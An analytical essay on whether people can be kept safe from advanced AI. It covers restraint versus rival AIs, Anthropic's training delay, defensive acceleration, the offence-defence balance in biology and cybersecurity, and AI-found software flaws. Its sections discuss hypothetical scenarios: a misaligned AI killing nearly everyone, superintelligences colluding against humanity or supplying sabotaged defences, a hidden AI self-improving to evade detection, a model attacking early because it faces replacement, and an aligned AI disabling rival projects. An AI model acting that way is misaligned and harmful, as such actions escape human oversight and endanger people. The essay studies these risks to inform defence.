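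Landry asked whether the angel could prevent the harms that come from its own existence. Dakara replied that almost nothing can prevent all such harms, and gave two deliberately silly examples. Pirates who hunt guardian angels might destroy the Earth if a person accepts the angel's help, and worshippers on their way to meet the angel might destroy it if the person refuses. Since accepting and refusing both carry unknown dangers, those dangers are no reason to refuse.

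This argument works against a general fear of the unknown, but not against a specific reason to expect more danger on one side. Landry gives such a reason, claiming that self-sustaining machines need conditions that living things can't survive. An angel doesn't need chip plants or power stations, so the comparison leaves out the source of that danger.

Dakara answered that people would want an angel even though nobody knows what one is made of. But they would want one because an angel is good by definition and stays good. Dakara distinguished an AI that is willing but unable to protect people from one that has become unwilling. The angel comparison is a good answer to the worry about inability, but it does not address the worry about unwillingness. Dakara partly recognised this when telling Landry that the real disagreement was about whether the AI's values would change.

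### A vaccine tested for 150 years

Dakara's second comparison was a vaccine against cancer, which nobody would throw away merely because it might have an unknown effect. Landry replied that a vaccine is made of the same kind of stuff as the body it protects. Dakara then imagined a vaccine that was not organic but that doctors had tested for 150 years. They had given it to two-year-olds and found no side effects even by age 90, and none in their children or grandchildren. Dakara asked whether Landry would still reject it because of what it was made of.

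Landry answered that a superintelligence's effects grow exponentially, while a vaccine's don't. Finding no side effects is probably good enough for a system whose effects stay in proportion to its use, but it is nowhere near enough for an exponential process. Landry added that companies have reasons not to look very hard for effects they might have to pay for.

Landry is right that a long test can miss exponential growth. Suppose a harm starts at a billionth of the smallest noticeable size and doubles every ten years. After 150 years it has doubled 15 times and is still about 30,000 times too small to notice. It becomes noticeable after about 300 years.

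But the same slow growth gives people time to act once they notice the harm, since it would take another century to grow a thousandfold. A harm that doubled every year would leave them only ten years, but the test would have exposed it after about 30. Exponential growth alone therefore isn't enough to support Landry's conclusion. To escape the test and then overwhelm people, a harm has to grow slowly at first and speed up later, or already be irreversible when it becomes visible. Harm from the factory's solvent could be irreversible, and harm from a plant would speed up if the plant suddenly became able to build other plants.

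The test has another weakness that neither of them raised. A billion patients give doctors a billion chances to see a side effect that strikes individuals, but when a catastrophe would strike everybody at once, 150 years without such a catastrophe count as only 150 trials. Those trials would show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance was below about 2%, which is twenty times the constant hazard in the table above.

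The vaccine's formula also stays the same throughout testing. A superintelligence that kept improving would become a different system, and the early results would no longer apply to it. Dakara's example is therefore a much better argument for an AI that has stopped improving than for one that hasn't, though even then the 150 years of testing would have to start from zero once the AI stopped improving.

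### Overtaken by a rival

Petillo's main objection to all these forms of restraint is competition. If people are safe only because an AI holds itself back, somebody else will build one that doesn't, and the safe version will no longer matter. The restrained AI could try to prevent this with a pivotal act, such as disabling every rival project. But Petillo thinks it would face "a critical trade-off between power and integrity", because stopping everyone else takes the kind of power it had given up to stay safe.

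Dakara accepted that an aligned AI should carry out a pivotal act if it had to. The AI would do so because it wanted good outcomes, and it would use a gentler way if it found one. Dakara didn't think it was very wrong to do something that looks bad if the reason was good enough. Dakara also expected the first superintelligence, aligned or not, to stop anyone from building a second. Landry called this a fairy tale in which "the magic white knight always saves the day".

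Dakara's answer covers whether an aligned AI would be justified in acting, but not whether it could become powerful enough to act while keeping its own parts under control, which is the harder half of Petillo's dilemma. The AI would have to take over or destroy other countries' computers, and those countries couldn't tell whether the AI attacking them was aligned. Any mistake in its values would then be very hard to correct, because the AI would have removed everyone able to oppose it.

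In the best version of Dakara's plan, the AI would become powerful for a short period, stop its rivals while they were still weak, and then shrink. Judging by the hazard table, a brief period of high risk might be acceptable. But people could always start building rivals again, so somebody would have to keep watch for as long as people knew how to build chips. Keeping watch would take much less power than stopping the first rivals, because the guard would face only beginners. The need for a guard would still rule out an AI that destroyed itself after 20 years and left none behind.

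The plan also requires the AI to have a long lead over its rivals. If it stops improving when it is six months ahead and they keep their pace, they catch up in six months. Nobody has tested what a superintelligence would do with its lead, but a company recently tried holding itself back.

### Six weeks at Anthropic

In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI companies should slow the growth of capability "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers would stop at a warning sign, by choice or because they had to.

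In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had recently decided to delay its next model. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company put off training the model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

Anthropic's six-week delay probably had a tiny effect on the pace of AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is so small because Anthropic delayed only one stage of the work on one model and continued the rest of its research.

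Amodei also promised, as an experiment, that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to develop more capable ones, and proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. These waits have a larger effect because they apply to every new model. Lifland's estimates assume that developers continue them throughout the period of rapid progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

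| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months, for a 60–90-day wait | 3.5 to 5 months, for a 60–90-day wait | 126 days |

The delays are short because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Gould and Bostock note that Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two; both delays are much shorter than that. The two sets of estimates come from the same forecasting model, so they don't confirm each other.

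They also measure only lost time. If Anthropic's staff used the six weeks to fix a serious weakness, the next model's hazard rate could fall by far more than a three-day delay would suggest. A commenter under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capability to safety. It is too early to know what the pause or the reassignment achieved.

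The mathematician Olle Häggström was much less impressed. Amodei's September essay had reminded him of a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 50 when the only safe choice is to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström wrote that after seeing the 14-day promise, he should have said the driver slowed to 85 km/h.

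Petillo's dilemma helps explain why the restraint was so small. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that leading American companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that they seldom lead Chinese models by more than 6 to 12 months. Six weeks could therefore use up much of a company's lead. Amodei still considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

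Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same race and would pause AI research as soon as possible. Getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. A pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious. Lifland would resume research only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as the race allowed.

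Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have proposed such an agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, while people kept access to today's safe applications. Because the countries don't trust one another, much of the plan covers how each would check that the others were complying.

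Such an agreement would remove the worst part of Petillo's dilemma, because governments would restrain the rivals and no AI would need the power to do so alone. An AI that had stopped improving could help with inspections, and it would go out of date much more slowly if the systems it inspected had also stopped improving.

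## Defending people against other AIs

An agreement to halt would not protect people from a dangerous, unrestrained AI built by a government that secretly broke the agreement or a company that never joined it. A common reply is that trustworthy AIs could hold off such an AI, provided they outnumbered it and had more money and computing power. The factory AI would then be protecting people from a toxin someone else made rather than from its own solvent.

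### Strength in numbers

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. With its current weapons, North Korea might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, he writes, but today it is poor and isolated because other countries are far stronger. He expects a misaligned superintelligence to be limited in the same way in a world where aligned ones dominate.

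As a rough measure of intelligence, Barak uses computing power, which people can spend on attack, on defence or on ordinary business. If defenders have *D* units and attackers have *A*, and AI multiplies the effect of each unit by *k*_D for defenders and *k*_A for attackers, then

$$\text{defenders' advantage} = \frac{D \times k_D}{A \times k_A}$$

Suppose defenders have 100 times as much computing power as attackers. If AI helps both sides equally, the defenders keep that 100-fold advantage. If it helps attackers 20 times as much as defenders, the advantage falls to fivefold, and if it helps them 200 times as much, the attackers are ahead. Barak accepts that AI may help the two sides by different amounts and points out that the difference can't be infinite, but this doesn't show that it is less than 100-fold.

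Barak also argues that very large attacks are disproportionately hard, since killing a thousand people at once is much harder than killing as many in small attacks. This applies better to bombs than to diseases, which spread without further effort from the attacker. The North Korean example has a weakness too, because the country's far stronger opponents didn't stop it from building nuclear weapons. They rely on its leaders' fear of retaliation, which an AI with hidden copies of itself might not share.

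Barak would put more effort into detecting dangerous users than into training models to refuse them. If a model wrongly answers 1% of dangerous requests, somebody who asks 100 times will probably get an answer. But if monitors flag 5% of such requests, the same person has a 99.4% chance of being flagged at least once. Both results assume that requests are independent, and an attacker who learned what the monitors look for would be flagged less often.

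### Building the defences first

In *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2024), Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, called for "defensive acceleration", meaning faster development of technologies that help people withstand attacks. His examples include better vaccines and the satellite internet network Starlink.

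*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) applies this idea to a well-known scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In the scenario's worse ending, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 wins the trust of governments and then kills nearly everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. Buterin objects that only one side benefits from AI. The scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, but people's defences have hardly improved. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

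An AI that already held a powerful position might not risk a war against people if its attack would probably fail in part, though Buterin doesn't claim that people would win cleanly. His defences would fail if the AI controlled every local security force, could hack them all at once, or controlled information so completely that nobody wanted to resist. To protect people from persuasion, he would give them AIs that are loyal to them and only slightly weaker than the persuading AI. It would be enough to start with politicians, civil servants and programmers.

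Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, who worked on computer security and nanotechnology, made a similar proposal in an earlier paper, *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*. They regard civilisation as already a superintelligence, made up of people, companies and governments that want different things and limit one another. They argue that many advanced AIs, working for different owners, should join this arrangement so that none can dominate. They reject the idea of building one perfectly benevolent AI to look after everyone.

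To defend against physical attacks, Peterson and colleagues suggest an "active shield", a network of machines that watch for weapons and for faults in one another. The machines would show people what they observed only if it met criteria that everyone had agreed on in advance. They would also act immediately against any machine in the network that malfunctioned. The network would have to run on computers that attackers couldn't take over, since anyone who hijacked the shield could use it as a weapon.

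### When all the best AIs are untrustworthy

*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) answers Buterin's essay point by point. Kokotajlo's main objection is that in the AI 2027 scenario, nobody learns how to make a loyal AI until it is too late. In the same discussion, Abram Demski added that the defensive technology would also come from AIs, and that if all the best ones were working together against people, they could supply defences that didn't work.

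Tom Davidson suggested that the company could test for this by asking its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and asking human experts for their own 50. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had left out, people would have reason to be suspicious. Kokotajlo replied that people would disagree about what the omission meant. OpenAI doesn't pursue all the reforms that outsiders think would prevent a dangerous concentration of power, but most people don't treat that as proof of bad intentions. But he accepted Lukas Finnveden's point that the test might matter if the company's whole staff distrusted the AI and wanted better defences.

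Having several rival AIs doesn't guarantee that one of them will help people. Finnveden warned that misaligned superintelligences might join forces against humanity and divide what they gained. Another commenter thought that one of them might side with people instead if offered, say, 80% of all future resources, which is more than the third it would get by sharing with two other AIs. But people would have no way to enforce that bargain after the AI had won.

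Buterin's argument is convincing if one dangerous AI faces several trustworthy ones of similar strength. But if companies train all the leading AIs in the same way and make the same mistake, those AIs could share a fault, just as layers of defence can.

### Asking Godzilla for help

In *Godzilla Strategies*, alignment researcher John Wentworth compares using one AI to restrain another to asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla, which would leave the city with two monsters. He thinks such plans are brittle because people need the defending AI to notice problems that they can't see themselves. If it fails, they have no other way to discover the failure and recover. He argues that Tokyo's mayor should reject the plan even if nobody can find a flaw in it.

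One commenter, who worked for a data storage company, replied that engineers routinely build reliable machines from unreliable parts. The commenter would also limit what the overseer could do, for example by giving it only the power to switch the other AI off. Wentworth answered that error correction works because engineers have an excellent theory of it, and that no comparable theory exists for AI. Extra safeguards can also add risks, as Dakara's layers could.

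A "limbless Godzilla", a defensive AI whose only power is a stop button, is a good safeguard against an AI that people already own. It doesn't work against a stranger's AI, because the defender can't reach a switch to turn that AI off. The defensive AI would instead need to find the stranger's laboratory, persuade someone to raid it and get antidotes to anyone already exposed. It would need many more powers to do this, so Wentworth's worry about a second monster applies much more strongly to defence against outsiders.

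Another commenter pointed out that competition among the powerful often benefits the weak. Small states get better treatment when several superpowers want their support, and voters do better when politicians have rivals. Dividing the same total amount of AI between rivals also wouldn't add more dangerous AI. Wentworth doubted that AIs would value human support enough to compete for it, since people would matter to them about as much as a fly matters to a person. People have the most to offer while they still own the power stations and data centres, so any bargaining is best done early.

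### A defender who has to ask permission

Defenders could have more resources than attackers and still lose because they can't use them freely. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that attacking may be easier than defending and that people may not trust a good AI enough to let it do what is needed. A defending AI may also be short of resources because its owners want it to do other work.

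Suppose the factory AI concludes that a stranger is preparing a toxin in a rented laboratory abroad. The AI's owners have to believe it, a court has to approve a search, and the other country's police have to cooperate. The law constrains only the defender, because the stranger's AI will break it whenever that helps. Even if the factory AI could shut down the laboratory by itself, most people would be alarmed to learn that it had that power.

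Byrnes thinks cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society are unlikely to solve these problems. One drastic alternative is to stop anyone from building such AIs. Another is to rely on friendly AIs that don't wait for human approval, which would remove the delay but also the chance to correct them.

Buterin's best reply is to choose defences that work without anyone's permission. He wants to "armor the sheep" instead of hunting the wolves. An air filter works without identifying an attacker, and installing one gives nobody power over anyone else. Kokotajlo answered that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't put everyone in body armour. Both approaches have a place, but armour is better wherever people can afford enough of it, because it also protects them if the people hunting attackers turn out to be untrustworthy.

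### An AI that hides

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd supposes that developers succeed in making AIs that follow orders. In his scenario, more and more people own such AIs, until someone orders one to hide, improve itself and attack before anyone else does. Herd expects the worst owners to attack first, because more decent ones would hesitate to risk mass destruction.

A commenter pointed out that if the first to strike almost always wins, a well-meaning group could use the same advantage to stop dangerous AIs from spreading. Herd agreed that the same abilities would make either an attack or this defence possible, but feared that well-meaning people would wait too long. After further discussion, Herd concluded that the first groups to control such AIs would probably act before the technology spread, even at some risk.

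Whether a small hidden AI can catch up depends on how fast each side grows. Buterin said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, their relative strengths stay the same. If an AI's growth rate rises as it gets stronger, a small lead widens. The worst case is a sudden breakthrough that lets its discoverer take over before anyone else has it.

A hidden AI that starts with a thousandth of the defenders' resources never catches up if both sides' resources grow equally fast. If its resources double every month while theirs double every year, it catches up in about 11 months. But growth like that takes machines, electricity and raw materials, which are hard to conceal. If the defenders have a 20% chance of finding the AI each month, it has only a 9% chance of staying hidden for 11 months. But if 30 such AIs tried this separately, the chance that at least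 one would stay hidden that long is 93%. The number of people who can order such an attempt therefore matters a great deal. Herd thinks the world could survive a handful of government-controlled superintelligences, though not indefinitely.

Some hostile AIs may act before they are strong. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that a model facing replacement within months might prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. Failed early attempts would warn people and let defenders practise on weaker opponents. But the AIs caught this way would mostly be the impatient ones, so those still undetected may be more careful.

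### How the balance changes with investment

The *offence-defence balance* is how hard it is to cause a harm compared with how hard it is to prevent it, at given levels of skill and spending. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the overall balance for AI "unclear and often contentious". *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* argues that there is no single balance. That seems right, since defending a border and stopping an epidemic have little in common. A world with ten dangerous technologies needs a defence against each, and if each defence works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten work only about 60% of the time.

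Even for one kind of attack, the balance can change as both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, measure it by comparing the defender's spending *D* with the least an attacker must spend to reach a chosen level of success:

$$R(D) = \frac{D}{\text{minimum attack spending}}$$

*R* is the cost of a defence divided by the cost of defeating it, so a larger *R* means an easier attack. If it takes $3 million to defeat a $1 million defence, *R* is one-third. *R* can change as spending on defence grows, although some earlier writers treated it as fixed, so that a $2 million defence would take $6 million to defeat. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a wall along a border. Half a wall is nearly useless because the attacker can go round it, so building the other half much more than doubles the protection. In 1940, Germany got past France's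 Maginot Line partly because the fortifications didn't extend along the Belgian border.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of invasions and of attacks on software, increased spending by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call *offensive-then-defensive scaling*. When spending is low, increasing it mainly helps attackers find gaps. Once defenders have covered almost everything, attackers gain little from searching further.

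Suppose a medicine supply chain contains 100 weak points where someone could introduce a contaminated ingredient, and nobody has a list of them. Each day of searching gives a side a 0.1% chance of finding any particular weak point. Defenders close whatever they find, and attackers can use whatever they find that the defenders missed. If both sides search for *N* days, the chance that one of them has missed a given weak point is *m* = 0.999ᴺ, so

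$$\text{usable weak points} = 100 \times (1-m) \times m$$

on average.

| Days of searching by each side | Weak points the attacker can use, on average | Chance that there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 | 1 | 63% |
| 100 | 8.6 | Over 99.9% |
| 700 | 25 | Practically 100% |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 49% |
| 7,000 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.5% |

AI lets both sides search more, which moves them down the table. The world gets more dangerous for the first few hundred days' worth of searching and then much safer. Someone who stopped measuring at 700 days would reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that attackers always gain. Because the attacker needs only one gap, they still have about an even chance of finding a way in after 5,000 days, when the defenders have found more than 99% of the weak points.

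### Getting stuck in the dangerous stage

Defenders get the favourable result at the bottom of the table only if they do the searching. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that this result assumes companies will invest in defence. If the attacker searches for 5,000 days and the defender for 500, about 60 of the 100 weak points are open. A rich company might keep up while its small suppliers don't, and contaminated ingredients could reach it through them.

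New weak points can also appear faster than anyone covers the old ones. If the factory AI opens plants with 100 new weak points, and each side has searched them for only 700 days, attackers can again use about 25 of them. Landry's worry about a growing control burden applies here too, although the danger comes from outside. To benefit from the later stage, the AI may have to expand more slowly than it could.

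Attackers can also weaken existing defences. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a mathematical model of cybersecurity, compares how much attackers and defenders each gain from an extra unit of AI. In the model, attackers' AI both strengthens their attacks and makes defences less effective. The second effect grows with the amount of defence, so adding more defence doesn't always make a heavily defended target harder to attack.

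Some contests have no fixed set of gaps to close. In missile defence, an interceptor can stop only one missile, so the defender needs more interceptors whenever the attacker adds missiles. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the conditions for their pattern probably don't hold there, though they may hold for defence against drone swarms. Finding a gap helps only if someone can close it in time, and closing gaps in time is the main problem in biology.

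### When knowing the cure isn't enough

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Regulators didn't authorise the first vaccines of this kind until December, after large trials. By the end of 2021, more than half the world's people had received a dose of some COVID vaccine, but in low-income countries only about one in ten had. An AI that designed the vaccine in a second would have saved only a few days. It could have saved more time by planning trials and running factories, but people's immune systems would still have needed weeks to respond.

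If infections in an epidemic double every three days, 100 infections become about 100 million in two months, unless something slows the spread. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants the world to be able to produce a new vaccine in 100 days. Even that would be too late to prevent most of the harm from such an epidemic.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, warn that biology may greatly favour offence. A very capable AI might not easily find a cure for something a somewhat weaker one had helped make. If so, more computing power for the defenders, which Barak counts on, would help less than his ratio suggests.

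The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives reasons for concern but doesn't settle how large the attackers' advantage is. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But an attacker needs more than information, and the report says it is hard to judge how far practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials and equipment, still hold novices back.

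### Screening, detection and clean air

Defenders can make dangerous synthetic DNA harder to buy. Many companies that make synthetic DNA check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found that AI could redesign harmful proteins in ways that some screening software missed. Before publishing, they told the software's makers, most of whom improved their products. The updated software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

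In this case, defenders used AI to find a weakness before attackers did, but the software only protects people if companies use it. In May 2025, a US executive order gave the White House science office 90 days to revise the government's rules on screening, and the deadline passed without new ones. The existing rules covered only buyers with federal funding, so others could avoid screening by using a company that didn't do it.

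Secret biological laboratories are harder to detect than nuclear weapons programmes. Peterson and colleagues note that satellites can detect much of what a nuclear programme needs, while a biological attack might need only a small laboratory and a few people. They estimate that preventing such an attack through surveillance would take about as much monitoring as a police state does. This is a strong reason to look for the disease instead of the laboratory.

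Early detection is valuable because outbreaks can grow quickly. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found a week earlier is a fifth of the size. One method is to sequence all the genetic material in sewage, which can reveal a virus that nobody knew to look for. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* (2025), Simon Grimm and colleagues found that the amount of sequencing needed varied greatly with the virus and with how laboratories processed samples. The method's usefulness therefore depends on how much sequencing governments pay for, and also on whether anyone acts on a warning.

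Clean air and masks work even if nobody has identified the disease. Buterin guesses that better air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, rapid testing and quarantine by a factor of 3, and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5. If these effects multiply, they cut spread by a factor of 18. A person with measles infects about 15 others when nobody is immune, so that number would fall to about 0.8 and outbreaks would die out.

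That result depends on nearly everyone having the protection. If it covers a fraction *c* of the occasions when people would infect one another, each case leads to

$$R = R_0\left(1 - c + \frac{c}{18}\right)$$

others, where *R*₀ is the number without protection. For a disease with an *R*₀ of 3, the measures stop an epidemic once they cover about 71% of these occasions. For measles, they have to cover about 99%. Partial coverage still slows an epidemic and gives people more time to make a vaccine, so it is more useful than half a wall.

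Reusable respirators could protect the workers who supply food, water and electricity. Under US workplace rules, a well-fitted half-mask respirator is assumed to cut the wearer's exposure to a tenth. At an assumed $30 each, respirators for 50 million workers would cost $1.5 billion, far less than a serious pandemic would. Unlike a vaccine, they can be stockpiled before an attack, although workers also need training and spare filters.

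Buterin admits that his biological defences would do little against mosquito-sized drones or mirror life (hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). Preventing anyone from making mirror life looks far easier than living with it afterwards.

### What a head start is worth

The defenders' main advantage is that the best-funded companies usually reach a new capability first. Pilz and colleagues explain that as AI training gets cheaper and more efficient, more people can afford any given level of performance, but each budget also buys better performance, so the largest investors move further ahead. Dangerous capabilities therefore tend to appear first in the leaders' models and spread later, which gives the leaders time to use their models to prepare defences.

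Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost halved about every six months. At that rate, someone with a hundredth of the leader's budget would catch up in about three and a half years. The wait would end immediately if a company published its model, and could end as quickly if someone stole it. The lead also disappears if the leaders' models stop improving at the relevant task, because others can then catch up.

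A head start protects people fully only if it lasts longer than it takes to deploy the protection. If deployment takes *T* years and others catch up after *L* years, people go without full protection for *T* − *L* years, or for no time if *T* is less than *L*. The deployment times below are illustrative.

| Protection | Time to deploy | Gap with a six-month head start | Gap with a two-year head start |
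|---|---|---|---|
| Better screening software | 2 months | None | None |
| Respirators for essential workers | 1 year | 6 months | None |
| Cleaner air in most public buildings | 10 years | 9.5 years | 8 years |

A lead of a few months helps a lot with securing software but very little with upgrading buildings. If AI development sped up everywhere, rivals might catch up in three months instead of six, while installing ventilation might still take just as long. Someone who measured only the defenders' AI lead could easily conclude, wrongly, that people were safe.

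Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about what would happen if the defenders' AI were behind. Kokotajlo thought that aligned AIs six months behind a misaligned one would probably lose, and he expected the extra work of aligning an AI to delay a company by more than three months. Davidson thought a six-month lag might be fine, because a misaligned AI would need years to build enough factories and machines to take over. His argument is more reassuring about attacks that need a lot of machinery than about diseases, which need much less. Slow construction would also delay defences such as air filters.

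Deployment can take longer than the technology requires because people don't want to pay for it or change their habits. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked in the same discussion why nobody had already built an AI that talks people out of delusions that other AIs have encouraged. Peterson and colleagues had made a similar complaint about computer security. Engineers have known most of the techniques for building secure systems since the 1960s and 1970s, but replacing everything that runs on insecure ones would be enormously expensive. Peterson and colleagues expect organisations to respond to a major breach by spending more on familiar methods that don't work. Barak is more hopeful, pointing to how quickly governments imposed strict measures during the COVID-19 pandemic, but still judges in *State of AI safety* (2026) that society isn't ready for AI.

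A head start can cause conflict. Peterson and colleagues note that engineers could simulate advanced nanotechnology long before they could build it, which would give them time to design defences. But the first side able to build it might attack before the other side's defences were ready. Knowing this, each side might strike early out of fear, even if neither wanted a war. The best outcome would be for everyone to deploy a shared defence at the same moment, but Peterson and colleagues "see no simple answer" to the problem of preventing early strikes.

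Buterin also differs from Pilz and colleagues on how widely to share powerful AI. Buterin wants capabilities to spread so that nobody depends on a single dominant AI staying benevolent. Pilz and colleagues want the leaders to use their lead time to prepare before capabilities spread. A company could do some of both by giving hospitals, screening companies and other defenders access to a model before releasing it to everyone. Early access wouldn't help with protection that takes ten years to install, such as systems for cleaning the air. Governments would have to start installing those before anyone had the dangerous capability, which is easier to justify because cleaner air would also protect people from flu.

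## What cybersecurity shows so far

Computer security has the best measurements of whether defences keep pace. Attackers and defenders already use AI, and researchers can count flaws and measure how long repairs take. AI may also change this field sooner than most. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that everything in the field is digital, so AIs can generate their own training data by practising against one another.

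### One flaw from discovery to installation

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the program's owner never intended, such as read private files. In October 2026, news broke of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of the world's websites depend on. *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol played a key role in finding them. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that PHP's developers released emergency fixes, and that OpenAI said AI had found the flaws before attackers did.

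A website was safe only after somebody had found the flaws, confirmed they were real, written and released a fix, and installed it on that site's server. AI has made finding flaws much faster. It also helps confirm them and write fixes, though a person normally checks the result before releasing it. Installation depends most on people, because every organisation that uses PHP has to install the fix separately. ABC News' *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* (2026) describes governments and companies working through the night to update their systems.

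Much of the delay at this last stage has nothing to do with intelligence. Suppose the computer that controls the insulin line at one of the factories has a flaw. However quickly an AI writes the fix, the engineers want to test it on a spare computer first, and then they have to wait for the current batch to finish before they can stop the line.

### What favours each side

Lohn collected nine arguments that defenders have the advantage in computer security and nine that attackers do.

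| In the defender's favour | In the attacker's favour |
|---|---|
| Defenders design the systems where the fight takes place | One success is enough |
| They can recover from damage | Attackers choose the victim |
| They can watch their own networks | They choose the moment |
| They can bring in extra resources on the spot | They choose the goal |
| An attacker must get through every layer | Targets are easy to find |
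| Defenders outnumber attackers | Defences have to work reliably |
| Attacks take time | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
| Attacks risk escalation | The same weaknesses recur in many places |
| Attackers lack legitimacy | Failures can spread between connected systems |

The claim that an attacker must get through every layer and the claim that one success is enough apply to different attackers. A spy who wants the factory AI's recipes has to get past all of that company's defences. A criminal who only wants money can try a thousand companies and needs just one of them to have left a gap. A flaw in PHP helps the criminal because it exposes many companies at once, much as a shared blind spot disables many layers.

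Lohn concludes, in what he calls a preliminary assessment, that AI will strengthen some of these advantages, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged, so there is no single answer about which side it helps. Counting the nine arguments on each side doesn't settle the question either, since one may matter more than the other eight. But the table suggests where AI will help attackers first. AI shortens the time an attack takes, which removes one of the defenders' advantages, and it does little to reduce their bureaucracy. Attackers can also use less reliable tools than defenders can, since a criminal can make money with a tool that fails nine times in ten, while a hospital can't install an update that fails even one time in ten.

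The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation of experts, is more definite about the next few years, predicting that they will favour attackers. AI can readily reduce finding flaws, building attacks and deceiving people to fewer, quicker steps. Defenders also have to check alarms, coordinate teams and keep complicated systems running while they repair them, which is harder to shorten.

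In the longer term, the experts consulted see a possible lasting advantage for defenders. AI could continuously look for flaws, fix them and watch for intruders, using a complete and current picture of the organisation's systems that attackers would struggle to match. This resembles the pattern in which more investment by both sides helps attackers first and defenders later. However, the experts warn that there is no accepted way to measure how good AI is at attack or defence. Their forecast therefore rests mostly on judgement, and it depends on organisations paying for the new defences.

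### Flaws found and flaws fixed

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran an early public test of automated repair called the AI Cyber Challenge. The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs, and in the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams searched the programs for flaws and wrote fixes without human help. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and fixed 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and fixed 11 of them. The average task cost about $152.

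So under test conditions, AI repair was not far behind AI discovery, even with models much weaker than those of late 2026. But the contest ended once a fix worked, so it didn't test whether overworked volunteers would accept the fix or whether large numbers of users would install it.

Mozilla has gone further with software that people use, its Firefox browser. It reports in *The zero-days are numbered* that Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security flaws in Firefox 148. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then found 271 more, all of which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. In 2025, a single such flaw in so well-defended a program would have been an emergency. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla attributes the jump to large improvements in both the models and its engineers' methods for steering them and filtering out false reports.

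Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to everyone and gave about 50 organisations early access so that they could repair important software first. Pilz and colleagues had recommended this kind of head start. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May update on the programme, Anthropic and these partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. It keeps a public count of what happened to the flaws its models found in open-source software (Anthropic, 2026).

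| Stage | Flaws, as of 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
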